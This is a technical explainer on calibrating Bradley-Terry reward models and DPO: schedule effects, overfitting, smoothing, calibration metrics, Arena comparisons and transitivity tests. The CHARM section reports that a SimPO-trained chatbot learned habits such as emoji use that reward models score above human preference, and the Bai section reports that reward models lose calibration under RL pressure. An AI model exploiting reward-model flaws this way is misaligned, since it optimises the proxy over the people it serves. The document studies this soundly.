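With only ten comparisons of A and C, the model predicts that people choose A over C 77.9% of the time, when the true rate is 30%. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a total divergence of 17.3 over the 210 votes. The fitted scores reduce this to 6.2, of which 5.2 comes from the ten votes on A and C. The fit has a very large error on this rare pair because that allows small improvements on two common ones.

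The ranking in the second row is A, B, C. It would be B, C, A if A–B were the pair compared least often, and C, A, B if B–C were. Whoever schedules the comparisons could therefore put any of the three first without changing anyone's preferences.

### Ratings depend on who meets whom

Hamilton and colleagues prove in general that if log-odds don't add up along chains of players, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Their proof uses schedules without loops, where only one chain of opponents connects any two players, so the fitted gap between those players' ratings is the sum of the log-odds along that chain. In the cycle, the chain from A through B to C gives a gap of 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.69, while comparing A and C directly gives −0.85.

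They also prove that, if the win probabilities stay fixed, any fixed schedule that connects all the players leads to exactly one final set of ratings. This is convenient for anyone running a leaderboard, but the ratings settle down whether or not the model is right, so stable ratings are no evidence that it is.

The problem can occur without a cycle. In one of their test games, three players can play only rock or scissors, and they choose rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With a coin flip to settle draws, the first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70%, and the first beats the third 90%. These results all give the same ranking, but the first two rates imply 84.5% for the last pair under Bradley-Terry. If the second and third players never meet, the fitted model predicts that the second would beat the third 79.4% of the time instead of 70%. Finding out whether human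 preferences between chatbot answers contain cycles requires tests on real votes, but smaller departures from the model, such as this one, are enough to make fitted scores depend on the schedule.

In practice, comparisons are rarely spread evenly across pairs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a Bradley-Terry fit to score a software agent's attempts at a task. For eight attempts, it makes 20 of the 28 possible comparisons, in rounds modelled on Swiss tournaments, which pair entrants with similar records. Lopsided pairings are therefore the most likely to be skipped, and if the judgements don't follow Bradley-Terry, the choice of pairs affects the scores.

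Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO also finds the closest fit in divergence, weighted by the number of comparisons, but only among the rewards that the language model can express. DPO can therefore miss people's scores even when their choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. In the paper's example, A, B and C have true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and a toy language model has one adjustable number, which raises A's probability and lowers B's by the same factor. If nearly all the votes compare A with C, training correctly gives A a 73.1% chance of beating C, but it does so by moving the implied scores to 1, −1 and 0. The model then implies that A beats B 88.1% of the time, although people choose B over A 73.1% of the time, and B, the best answer, becomes the least likely. A real language model has far more adjustable numbers,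 so the example shows that a reversal can happen but not how often it does.

Disagreement between users has a similar effect. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), raising one answer's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses how DPO ranks two other answers. The paper stresses that the reversal would occur even with infinite data.

Pukdee and colleagues simulated the effect of extra data, using small networks and 16 items. They built two sets of preferences that share the same closest Bradley-Terry model, but only one set follows that model exactly. The table gives the average error in the predicted probabilities.

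| Comparisons | Preferences follow Bradley-Terry | Preferences don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The scores came about equally close to the same target in both cases. So a developer who refit the model on fresh data and got nearly the same scores could conclude that sampling error was small, but not that the probabilities were right.

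### One vote per pair

If people do follow Bradley-Terry, the schedule of comparisons no longer changes the eventual answer, but it still changes how many votes the fit needs. Pukdee and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that shrinks as the comparisons better connect the answers on which the model will be tested.

They tested this on real datasets by training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four collections and evaluating all of them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers. The model trained on SHP, the best-connected collection, reached 78.4% accuracy. Those trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety, reached 74.0% and 74.8%. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself did best, at 82.2%. Connectivity doesn't fully explain these differences, since HH-RLHF had almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly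 lower accuracy. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the experiment doesn't measure agreement with people.

A different problem appears when most pairs have only one vote. The observed frequency is then 0 or 100%, and no finite score gap matches it. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three items whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first item with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The fitted gap between the first two is close to 1. The single vote goes to the first item with probability 73%, and the fit then places it infinitely far above the third. With probability 27% the vote goes to the third item, and the fit places that item infinitely far above the first, which is actually the best. The votes in this example follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so the infinite gaps come from having too few votes rather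 than from a wrong model.

A few more votes per pair reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. If people choose one answer 70% of the time, four voters will be unanimous in 25% of such pairs, and each of those pairs again pulls the gap between the two answers' scores towards infinity.

A reward model can't set each score gap freely, so whether its gaps grow without limit depends on how flexible it is. If it can score every preferred answer in the training data above its rival, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up all the scores. The next table shows the effect on pairs where people choose the favourite 73.1% of the time. A new voter on such a pair agrees with the recorded vote only 60.7% of the time, because the recorded vote may have gone to the less popular answer.

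| Gap in favour of the recorded winner | Predicted probability | Loss on the recorded vote | Average loss on a new vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.43 | 60.7% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 1.97 |

Training loss falls from each row of the table to the next, while loss on new votes nearly triples. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.69, and the network already does worse than that on new votes at a gap of 1. These figures are for pairs the network has memorised. On pairs it hasn't seen, it relies on the general patterns it has learned, but the stretched scores make those predictions more extreme too.

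Stretching the scores doesn't change their order, so accuracy need not fall. The consequences for DPO are more serious, because an infinite gap in scores pushes the probability of the rejected answer towards zero.

### Training length, label smoothing and penalties

The simplest way to avoid the kind of overfitting the InstructGPT team ran into is to stop training early, so developers have usually trained reward models for one epoch, a single pass through the data. *RLBFF* (2025) still did so, on the grounds that Bradley-Terry reward models overfit when trained for longer.

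In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) question the custom of training reward models for only one epoch. They trained reward models for different numbers of epochs and selected the best one for each combination of starting model and training data. Eight of these 18 models had trained for two epochs. The second epoch also didn't inherently hurt when they used reward models to train chatbots.

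The two findings needn't conflict. RewardBench 2 mostly measures reward accuracy, and a second epoch could improve the order of the answers while widening the gaps between their rewards. Measuring held-out loss or calibration on the same models would show whether this happens. Until then, developers who only want a ranking have some reason to try two epochs, but those who want to use the probabilities should be more careful.

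Label smoothing changes the target instead. The developer picks a small number ε and treats each vote as if it had gone the other way with weight ε. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show that for a recorded winner with a lead of d the loss becomes

loss = −log σ(d) + εd

The second term grows with the gap, so the minimum is now at a finite gap, log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε at 0.1, the value they used, a single vote moves the prediction towards 90%.

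The cap applies to every pair, however, so smoothing that reduces overconfidence on pairs with few votes also makes the model underconfident on pairs with many. If a pair has plenty of votes and its true frequency is 73.1%, smoothing moves the best prediction to 68.5%. Annotators who click at random a fifth of the time cause the same distortion, but here the developer adds it on purpose.

Wang and colleagues report that smoothing had small effects on accuracy. Unlike an ordinary reward model, theirs takes both answers as input together and predicts which one people prefer. With an 8-billion-parameter version, smoothing raised accuracy from 66.8% to 67.9% on data like the training set and from 80.0% to 80.7% on RewardBench, but lowered it from 80.3% to 79.5% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With 3 billion parameters, all three figures rose by 0.2 to 0.9 points. They didn't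 measure calibration, on which the formula predicts a larger effect.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy moves the labels part of the way towards the model's current predictions after each epoch. Pairs with many votes still end up near their observed frequencies, while a pair with a single vote has little influence. This fixes the three-item example, where uniform smoothing would still let one vote in four pick the wrong winner.

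Penalties on large scores, or on large changes to the network, also keep the gaps between scores finite. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* adds a penalty on squared scores because an attempt that wins all its comparisons would otherwise have an infinite score. The strength of such a penalty can matter more than the votes. For one vote on one pair, a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared scores gives the winner an 83.7% chance of being chosen, and a penalty of 0.01 times the sum gives 96.6%. Neither number measures how often people would choose that answer again. A developer can choose the strength that gives the lowest loss on held-out votes.

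*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a penalty that grows in inverse proportion to the model's remaining doubt, and proves that a prediction of 100% is therefore never optimal. The paper says this guarantees against over-optimization. That claim is too strong if the aim is to match how often people choose each option, because the proof doesn't rule out a prediction of 97%, which may be just as wrong.

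The training loss in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, includes a penalty on the square of the two answers' summed rewards. Rewards of 10 and −10 sum to zero, so this penalty fixes the zero point but doesn't limit the gap between the rewards. A separate penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values has to limit the gap.

The effect of adding a penalty varies between models. Wang and colleagues added a text-generation loss to ordinary reward models, as a penalty meant to stop the network from drifting too far. With the penalty, RewardBench accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model but fell from 72.8% to 71.2% for the 3-billion one. *RewardUQ*, which measured calibration as well as accuracy, found that model size and the starting model mattered most. It suggests that most earlier projects would have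 done better to start from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

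## Checking predicted probabilities against votes

Early stopping, smoothing and penalties all change how far apart a reward model places its scores, and so they change its choice probabilities. Finding out whether the new probabilities are right takes votes that played no part in training. The usual check goes like this:

1. Before training, set aside some prompts and some annotators.
2. For each held-out pair of answers, compute the choice probability of the favourite, meaning the answer with the higher score.
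3. Sort the pairs into bins by that probability: 50–55%, 55–60% and so on.
4. In each bin, compare the average prediction with the share of votes that went to the favourite.
5. Put an error bar on each share.

A reliability curve plots these shares against the predictions. If the model is calibrated, every point lies within its error bar of the diagonal.

Holding out prompts matters because a network can memorise votes on pairs it has seen. It also matters to hold out people, since a few of them often supply most of the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data at one stage of Anthropic's project. A random split of such data puts the same people in the training and test sets, so it tests whether the model predicts their votes, not a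 newcomer's.

*RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, so a pair with A at 70% against B also appears as B at 30% against A. This makes the curve symmetric around 50%. If the model is overconfident, the curve is flatter than the diagonal, because answers with predictions near 90% win less often than that and answers with predictions near 10% win more often. The reversed entries add no information, so the error bars should still use the original number of votes. Sorting pairs by the predicted probability of the answer that won doesn't work, because every bin then has a win rate of 100%.

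### One bin, and temperature scaling

Suppose a model predicts that the favourite will win with a probability of about 80% in each of 1,000 held-out pairs, and the favourites win 720 of them. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so the prediction is off by more than five standard errors. This standard error assumes that the votes are independent. If many votes share a prompt or an annotator, the analyst can resample whole prompts or annotators many times and see how much the share varies.

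A prediction of 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, and a frequency of 72% to log-odds of 0.94, so the score gaps in this bin are 1.47 times too wide. Dividing every score by 1.47 corrects them.

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by a single number T, the temperature. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of votes. This doesn't change the order of the answers or the model's accuracy. For a DPO-trained model, whose scores are β times a log-ratio of probabilities, this is the same as using a smaller β when converting those probabilities into a score.

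The best temperature T for one bin may be bad for another. Dividing by 1.47 turns a prediction of 95% into 88.1%. If people choose those favourites 93% of the time, this replaces a 2-point overestimate with a 5-point underestimate. Careless voting also causes this problem, because it shrinks large gaps by a greater factor than small ones. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, true frequencies of 70%, 90% and 99% need temperatures of 1.28, 1.45 and 2.18 to match the labels. A reliability curve that still bends after temperature scaling is a sign of careless voting or of a link function that isn't logistic.

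The votes that set T can't also test it. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, follow this rule with a related correction: they fit a scaling factor on one set of prompts and evaluate it on others. (Their factor matches one reward model's average score gap to another's, not to votes.)

Their experiments also show that accuracy is a poor measure of the scale of the scores. They trained 60 small reward models using five training losses, some on ordinary labels and some on soft targets, which set the target probability at, for example, 90% instead of 100%. With every combination of loss and soft target, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the result for ordinary labels, but the average score gap shrank to between 78% and 93% of its size with ordinary labels. Shrinking a gap to 78% of its size lowers a predicted probability of 80% to 75%.

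### Three summary measures

Researchers usually boil the comparison down to one number. The most common is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |average prediction − observed share|

The Brier score is calculated without bins, as the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the favourite won and 0 if it lost. Log loss is the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the voter's choice. It is the Bradley-Terry training loss applied to held-out votes. Lower is better for all three measures. The table gives their values for the bin above, where favourites won 72% of the time.

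| Prediction for every pair | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 8 points | 0.208 | 0.611 |
| 72% | 0 | 0.202 | 0.593 |
| 50% | 22 points | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The Brier score and log loss don't fall to zero even when the predicted probabilities are correct, because individual votes remain uncertain. A score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but both measures are good for comparing two models on the same votes.

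ECE has the opposite weakness. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), on reward models that grade reasoning step by step, warns that a model can get an ECE of zero by returning the average success rate for every input. A preference model can do the same by predicting 50% for every pair. If the analyst counts each pair in both orders, half the entries are wins, so the ECE is exactly zero even though the model can't tell which option people prefer. The analyst can detect this from the model's Brier score of 0.250 and log loss of 0.693.

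ECE also overstates the error in small samples, because chance deviations in either direction add to it. A perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100% would have an average ECE of about 4.4% on 500 pairs and about 1.4% on 5,000 pairs. An ECE of 3% could therefore be excellent or mediocre, depending on the number of pairs.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

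A bin predicted at 70% still passes a calibration check if half its pairs have a true frequency of 90% and the other half 50%, because the errors cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026), which extends calibration to whole rankings, shows the same cancellation in rain forecasts. A 30% forecast looks right when it rains on 20% of one kind of day and 40% of another, equally common kind.

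Collecting more single votes won't reveal the problem, because the bin's average converges on 70% either way. A model that distinguished the two kinds of pair would get a log loss of 0.509 instead of 0.611, but without such a model for comparison, 0.611 doesn't look suspicious.

A second vote on each pair, from a different person, does reveal it. If every pair in the bin really has a frequency of 70%, two people agree on 58% of pairs. If half the pairs are at 90% and half at 50%, they agree on 82% of the former and 50% of the latter, which averages to 66%. In general,

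agreement = m² + (1 − m)² + 2v

where m is the bin's average frequency and v is the variance of the true frequencies within it. The 8 points of extra agreement mean v = 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 points. With 1,000 pairs the standard error of the agreement rate is about 1.5 points, so 2,000 votes are plenty to show that something is wrong in the bin. They don't show which pairs are at 90%.

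Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard, without bins, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They define the error as the average squared difference, over individual pairs, between the predicted and actual shares of annotators who prefer a given answer. They designed it for a group of reward models that vote, but it works equally well for Bradley-Terry probabilities. A model that predicts 70% for every pair in the example has an error of 0.04.

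Halpern and colleagues note that the obvious estimate of this error is biased upward, because a share based on a few votes is noisy. With four votes per pair in the example, the 70% model would appear to have an error of 0.0825, and a perfect model an error of 0.0425. The excess in both cases is the sampling variance p(1 − p)/4, averaged over the pairs. An analyst can estimate this variance from the votes and subtract it.

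Real reward models seem to favour one answer about as strongly when annotators disagree about which is better as when they agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MultiPref, which has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five for each of about 12,000. In MultiPref, a large public model from the Skywork series gave the answer it scored higher an average probability of 84% when no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 76% when most annotators had called the pair a tie.

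Zhang and colleagues also trained their own Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, using either the majority's choice or every annotator's choice. On pairs where annotators agreed, the model trained on majorities assigned an average probability of 79% to the response it scored higher, compared with 67% for the model trained on all votes. A gap in this direction is expected because majority voting amplifies preferences. If 70% of people prefer A, a majority of three voters will prefer A 78% of the time, and a majority of five will do so 84% of the time. A model that fits those majority figures perfectly will overestimate how often individuals choose A. Training on every vote removes this distortion, but Zhang and colleagues found that the models still did not distinguish pairs where annotators disagreed from pairs where they agreed.

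### Anthropic's check in 2022

Bai and colleagues ran one of the earliest detailed calibration checks on reward models, which they call preference models, for a chatbot. Crowdworkers talked with a chatbot and chose between two possible replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply for the helpfulness data, while for the harmlessness data they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. It left out votes that expressed the weakest available preference, so the frequencies cover only votes from people who had a reasonably clear opinion.

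The researchers held back 35% of the data instead of their usual 5% to get enough test votes. They plotted the reward model's accuracy against the score gap, alongside the curve 1/(1 + exp(−gap)) that Bradley-Terry predicts. Models trained and tested only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. Models trained on the mixture were slightly underconfident, meaning that the higher-scored responses won a little more often than predicted.

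This is good evidence that a plain Bradley-Terry loss, with a single pass through the data, can produce well-calibrated probabilities. It applies to the average choices of crowdworkers, where both the crowdworkers and the replies are like those in the training data. It is weak evidence about anyone else's choices, because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

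Bai and colleagues concluded from the good curves that a chatbot that reaches a given score during reinforcement learning should beat a reference model at a predictable rate, provided its scores stay within the range they had checked. But reinforcement learning pushes scores upwards, and they report that their reward models became less calibrated and less robust at higher scores. They attributed this to a shortage of training data in that range.

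Some of their evidence for problems with high-scoring replies is a drop in accuracy, which doesn't by itself show poor calibration. Their final reward model picked the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time on replies from the initial chatbot, 70% on replies that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on replies from chatbots trained with reinforcement learning. Two good replies tend to have similar scores, so accuracy should fall even for a perfectly calibrated model, whose accuracy equals the average probability it gives to the reply it favours. The drop from 74% to 67% would be a calibration failure only if the reward model's average probability for its favoured reply hadn't dropped with it.

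A separate experiment gives better evidence. The researchers split the comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a chatbot to score highly on one reward model and checked it with the other. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Because both reward models may make the same mistakes, comparing their scores can miss errors that only people would notice.

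The most direct test went back to crowdworkers, who compared snapshots of the chatbot from different points in its training. One point of reward score corresponds to 174 points on the chess scale, so the scores predicted how far apart the crowdworkers' ratings should be. The chatbot did improve, but by much less than predicted. Bai and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- The conversations were different. During training, the chatbot added one reply to a conversation that other models had written, but in the test the competing snapshots wrote every turn.
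- Score gaps may not add up. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, A's real lead over C may be less than four.
- The reward model may simply have been wrong about the replies that reinforcement learning produced.

To separate these, they ran the reward model on the conversations from the crowdworker test. The predicted gain shrank considerably, so the change in conversations explained a significant part of the discrepancy, but a gap remained between the predictions and the crowdworkers' ratings. The reward model was well calibrated on held-out votes, but not on the outputs of a chatbot trained on its scores.

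### Newer reward models and benchmark labels

Most recent calibration figures come from benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench, which pair a better answer with a worse one and fix the correct choice in advance. These benchmarks don't record how often people would choose each answer. Suppose people would vote for the designated answer 70% of the time on every pair. A model that gives that answer a 70% probability each time matches people exactly, but its calibration error on the benchmark is 30 points because the designated answer always counts as correct. A model that predicts 99% each time looks almost perfect. A low expected calibration error (ECE) on such a benchmark means that the model's probabilities match how often it agrees with the labels, which is useful but doesn't show that they match people's votes.

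With that caveat, current models can be reasonably well calibrated. *RewardUQ* reports an ECE below 10% on RewardBench for several types of reward model built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers had kept only training settings with an ECE of at most 5% on other data, so these aren't typical untuned models. The smaller models mostly gave predictions close to 50%, and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns on a score that penalises confident mistakes, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in larger models.

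*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs probabilities for quality grades. On RewardBench, its best 32-billion-parameter version has an ECE of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 26.7% and 69.6% for a Qwen baseline of the same size. These ECEs are for predictions of whether an answer is bad, normal or good, so they aren't comparable with the *RewardUQ* figures.

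*WildReward* (2026) tests rescaling. Its reward models learn from ordinary users' conversations with chatbots. The researchers took half of a set of RM-Bench pairs and fitted

confidence = σ(a × score gap + b)

which is temperature scaling with an added constant. On the other half, the ECE was below 3%. The original scores could have been badly stretched and still passed, since the fit sets their scale. The result shows that two numbers can be enough to calibrate a reward model on pairs that resemble those used for the fit.

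### Reward models against Arena ratings

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use human votes, though at the level of whole chatbots. They used five public reward models to score many chatbots' answers to the 805 prompts in the AlpacaEval benchmark. A reward model's predicted win rate for one chatbot over another is the average of σ(score gap) over the prompts. They compared this with the win rate implied by the two chatbots' ratings on Chatbot Arena.

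In general, chatbots with higher Arena ratings also got higher reward scores. The exceptions were mostly chatbots that had been through preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO. Zhu and colleagues measure the discrepancy with what they call the mismatch degree:

mismatch degree = |predicted win rate − Arena win rate| / max(Arena win rate, 1 − Arena win rate)

The denominator lies between 0.5 and 1, so the error in percentage points is between 50% and 100% of the mismatch degree. The table shows results for a Skywork reward model comparing six chatbots with GPT-4o-mini.

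| Chatbot | Mismatch degree | Error in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO version | 0.639 | 32–64 points |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.225 | 11–23 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.155 | 8–16 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.088 | 4–9 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.048 | 2–5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 2–3 points |

The same reward model is nearly right about the Llama chatbots but very wrong about a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO. The ordinary Gemma-2-9B has a mismatch degree only a quarter as large. Most likely, the extra training taught the chatbot habits that reward models score more highly than people do. One example is emoji use. When Zhu and colleagues compared the SimPO version with GPT-4o-mini on new prompts, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the answers the Skywork model scored higher as in those it scored lower.

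One weakness of this comparison is that the human win rate is calculated from ratings, so it is itself a Bradley-Terry prediction rather than a count of votes between the two chatbots. Arena's visitors also wrote different prompts. In addition, the Arena figure counts a tie as half a win, while reward models almost never score two responses equally. If 40% of votes were ties, this difference could move a win rate by up to 20 points. That is enough to explain the smaller mismatches in the table, but not the mismatch of 32 points or more for the SimPO version. Three of the other four reward models also had mismatch degrees above 0.5 for that pairing, and the fourth had 0.162.

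Temperature scaling can't repair this kind of error, because dividing the scores by T narrows the gaps between them without changing which answer scores higher. Zhu and colleagues instead add a constant to all of the overvalued chatbot's scores so that its average predicted win rate matches the Arena figure. They then use the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of answers to 20,000 prompts and train the reward model further on those labels.

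The Skywork model's average accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.9% to 71.5%. The same extra training without the adjustment gave 70.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from the adjustment. Predicted win rates also moved closer to the Arena ones in comparisons with two chatbots that weren't used in the adjustment. The reward model with the smallest mismatch got slightly worse, from 66.3% to 66.0%. However, a model can match an average win rate and still be wrong on individual prompts, because its errors can cancel out, just as a bin can pass when every prediction in it is wrong.

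### Breaking errors down by task, score range and distance

An overall curve can hide opposite errors on different tasks. If favourites predicted to win 80% of the time win 72% on coding and 88% on casual chat, their combined win rate matches the prediction when there are equal numbers of each. Drawing a separate curve for each task solves this but leaves fewer votes in each bin. Ten bins for each of six tasks also make 60 comparisons, and about three will miss by at least two standard errors by chance.

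Reward models' accuracy certainly varies by task. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on Arena pairs with a clear human winner:

| Task | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The public model's favourites won 57% of these votes on coding and 71% on maths, so a calibrated model would have to give them those probabilities on average. Anyone who has the model's scores could check this without drawing a calibration curve. The standard error on coding is 3.5 points, which puts 57% only two standard errors above 50%, so the model's picks there are barely distinguishable from coin flips.

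In *CHARM*, the mismatch between the SimPO version of Gemma and GPT-4o-mini ranges from 0.322 on maths and reasoning prompts to 0.894 on factual questions. Since the formula takes the human win rate from Arena ratings, some of this range could arise because people may like the SimPO version more for some tasks than for others. Adjusting each category separately raised the Skywork model's RM-Bench average to 72.3%, compared with 71.4% for a single adjustment in the same experiment.

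Bradley-Terry predicts the same choice probability for a one-point score gap whether both answers score high or both score low. An analyst should check this separately by drawing one calibration curve for pairs with two high scores and another for pairs with two low ones. Because the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, it is safer to classify a score by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt than by using its raw value. A score counts as high if it is above most of the others.

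A reward model's calibration does not always worsen as inputs get further from its training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) tested reward models on unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. Both lowered accuracy, and unfamiliar responses lowered it more. Unfamiliar prompts left calibration roughly unchanged. Calibration was worst on responses that differed moderately from the training data, and it was better on very different responses than on familiar ones. This can happen because calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy, so a model that is close to guessing is well calibrated if it predicts close to 50%. Current models may behave differently.

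A reward model can also do well on average but make a few confident mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on answers written by people, and the best model chose the intended answer 86% of the time. In one pair about how American presidential elections work, the assistant admitted in one answer that it didn't know and suggested a web search, while in the other it gave a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. They had trained only on replies written by language models, and Bai and colleagues think this may be why they misjudged this human-written answer.

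## Testing whether one score per response is enough

A calibration curve checks one pair at a time, but Bradley-Terry also implies a relationship among the three pairs formed by responses A, B and C. The log-odds of choosing A over C should equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C. For example, if people choose A over B 73.1% of the time and B over C 73.1% of the time, they should choose A over C 88.1% of the time. To check this, an analyst collects votes on all three pairs and compares the log-odds for A over C with the sum of the other two.

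Log-odds measured from n votes have a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)). With 100 votes on each pair, the difference between the sum and the direct measurement has a standard error of 0.44, so A could win 76% of the votes against C instead of 88% by chance. If the true figure were 80%, the difference would be two standard errors from zero with about 175 votes on each pair.

This check would need about 8,000 votes on each pair to distinguish 88.1% from Thurstone's 89.1%, because the analyst has to measure all three frequencies. If the check fails clearly with a few hundred votes, the choice between a logistic and a normal link can't be the reason.

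### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Some conditions are looser than additivity and don't assume a particular link function. Suppose people choose A over B with probability p and B over C with probability q, and both are at least 50%. The usual conditions concern how often they choose A over C:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: at least 50% of the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the smaller of p and q.
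- Strong stochastic transitivity: at least as often as the larger of p and q.

The table shows what different results would rule out if p is 80% and q is 60%.

| A over C | Conditions that hold | Models ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85.7% | All three | None (Bradley-Terry predicts exactly this) |
| 82% | All three | Bradley-Terry and the simplest Thurstone model, but not every model with one score per item |
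| 70% | Weak and moderate | Every model that puts the score difference through a single increasing curve |
| 55% | Weak | Also Thurstone's model with correlated noise |
| 45% | None | Every model in which the higher-scored item is always the favourite |

Noise is correlated when the same passing mood or thought affects a person's view of two items. The choice probability then depends on the score gap divided by the noise in that comparison. This noise behaves like a distance, in that the noise between A and C is never more than the noise between A and B plus the noise between B and C. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so its ratio to the noise is at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. This guarantees moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity.

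A measured triple can land in the wrong row by chance. To account for this, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of worms choosing between odours, draws 10,000 plausible versions of each triple and calculates how often each condition holds.

Strong transitivity tends to fail when some of the items are alike. Suppose A2 is response A with a typo corrected, and B is a completely different response. People choose A2 over A 95% of the time because the two differ only in the typo. They choose A and B equally often, and choose A2 over B only 51% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 95%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo found a similar effect in 1969 when they asked people which of two shapes was larger. People told the sizes apart more reliably when the shapes were alike.

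*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* recounts that Tversky and Russo also proved that strong transitivity is equivalent to the following condition. If one item does better than another against some opponent, it must do at least as well against every other opponent. This condition fails if we also correct a typo in B, call the result B2, and find that A2 beats A 95% of the time while B2 beats A 51% of the time, but A2 beats B only 51% of the time while B2 beats B 95% of the time.

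A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on A2–A, A–B and A2–B predicts that people choose the first response in each pair 79%, 34% and 67% of the time. The true figures are 95%, 50% and 51%, so every prediction is off by about 16 points. A dataset that mixes lightly edited responses with unrelated ones could have this problem even if nobody's preferences go in a circle.

*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* also cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, which found little evidence that people violate weak transitivity but much evidence that they violate strong transitivity. Violations of strong transitivity are enough to make Bradley-Terry probabilities wrong.

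### Do people's preferences go in circles?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce cycles in people's preferences. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance as a sector of a disc, so small differences in the chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when the two gambles were neighbours and the better chance when they were far apart.

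He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair of gambles over five weekly sessions. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed cycles. Participant 1 took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicts 99.7% for that last pair, based on the sum of the log-odds of the four neighbouring pairs.

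A likelihood-ratio test can measure how badly Bradley-Terry fits this person's choices by comparing it with a more flexible version of the model on the same data. The statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the simpler model is right, it usually follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. Here the flexible version has a separate frequency for each of the ten pairs, while Bradley-Terry has four score gaps, so there are six extra parameters. The statistic is about 51, well above the 12.6 needed for significance at the 5% level. Each gamble won between 46% and 54% of its comparisons, so the fitted scores are nearly equal and Bradley-Terry predicts between 44% and 56% for every pair. The actual frequencies ranged from 15% to 85%.

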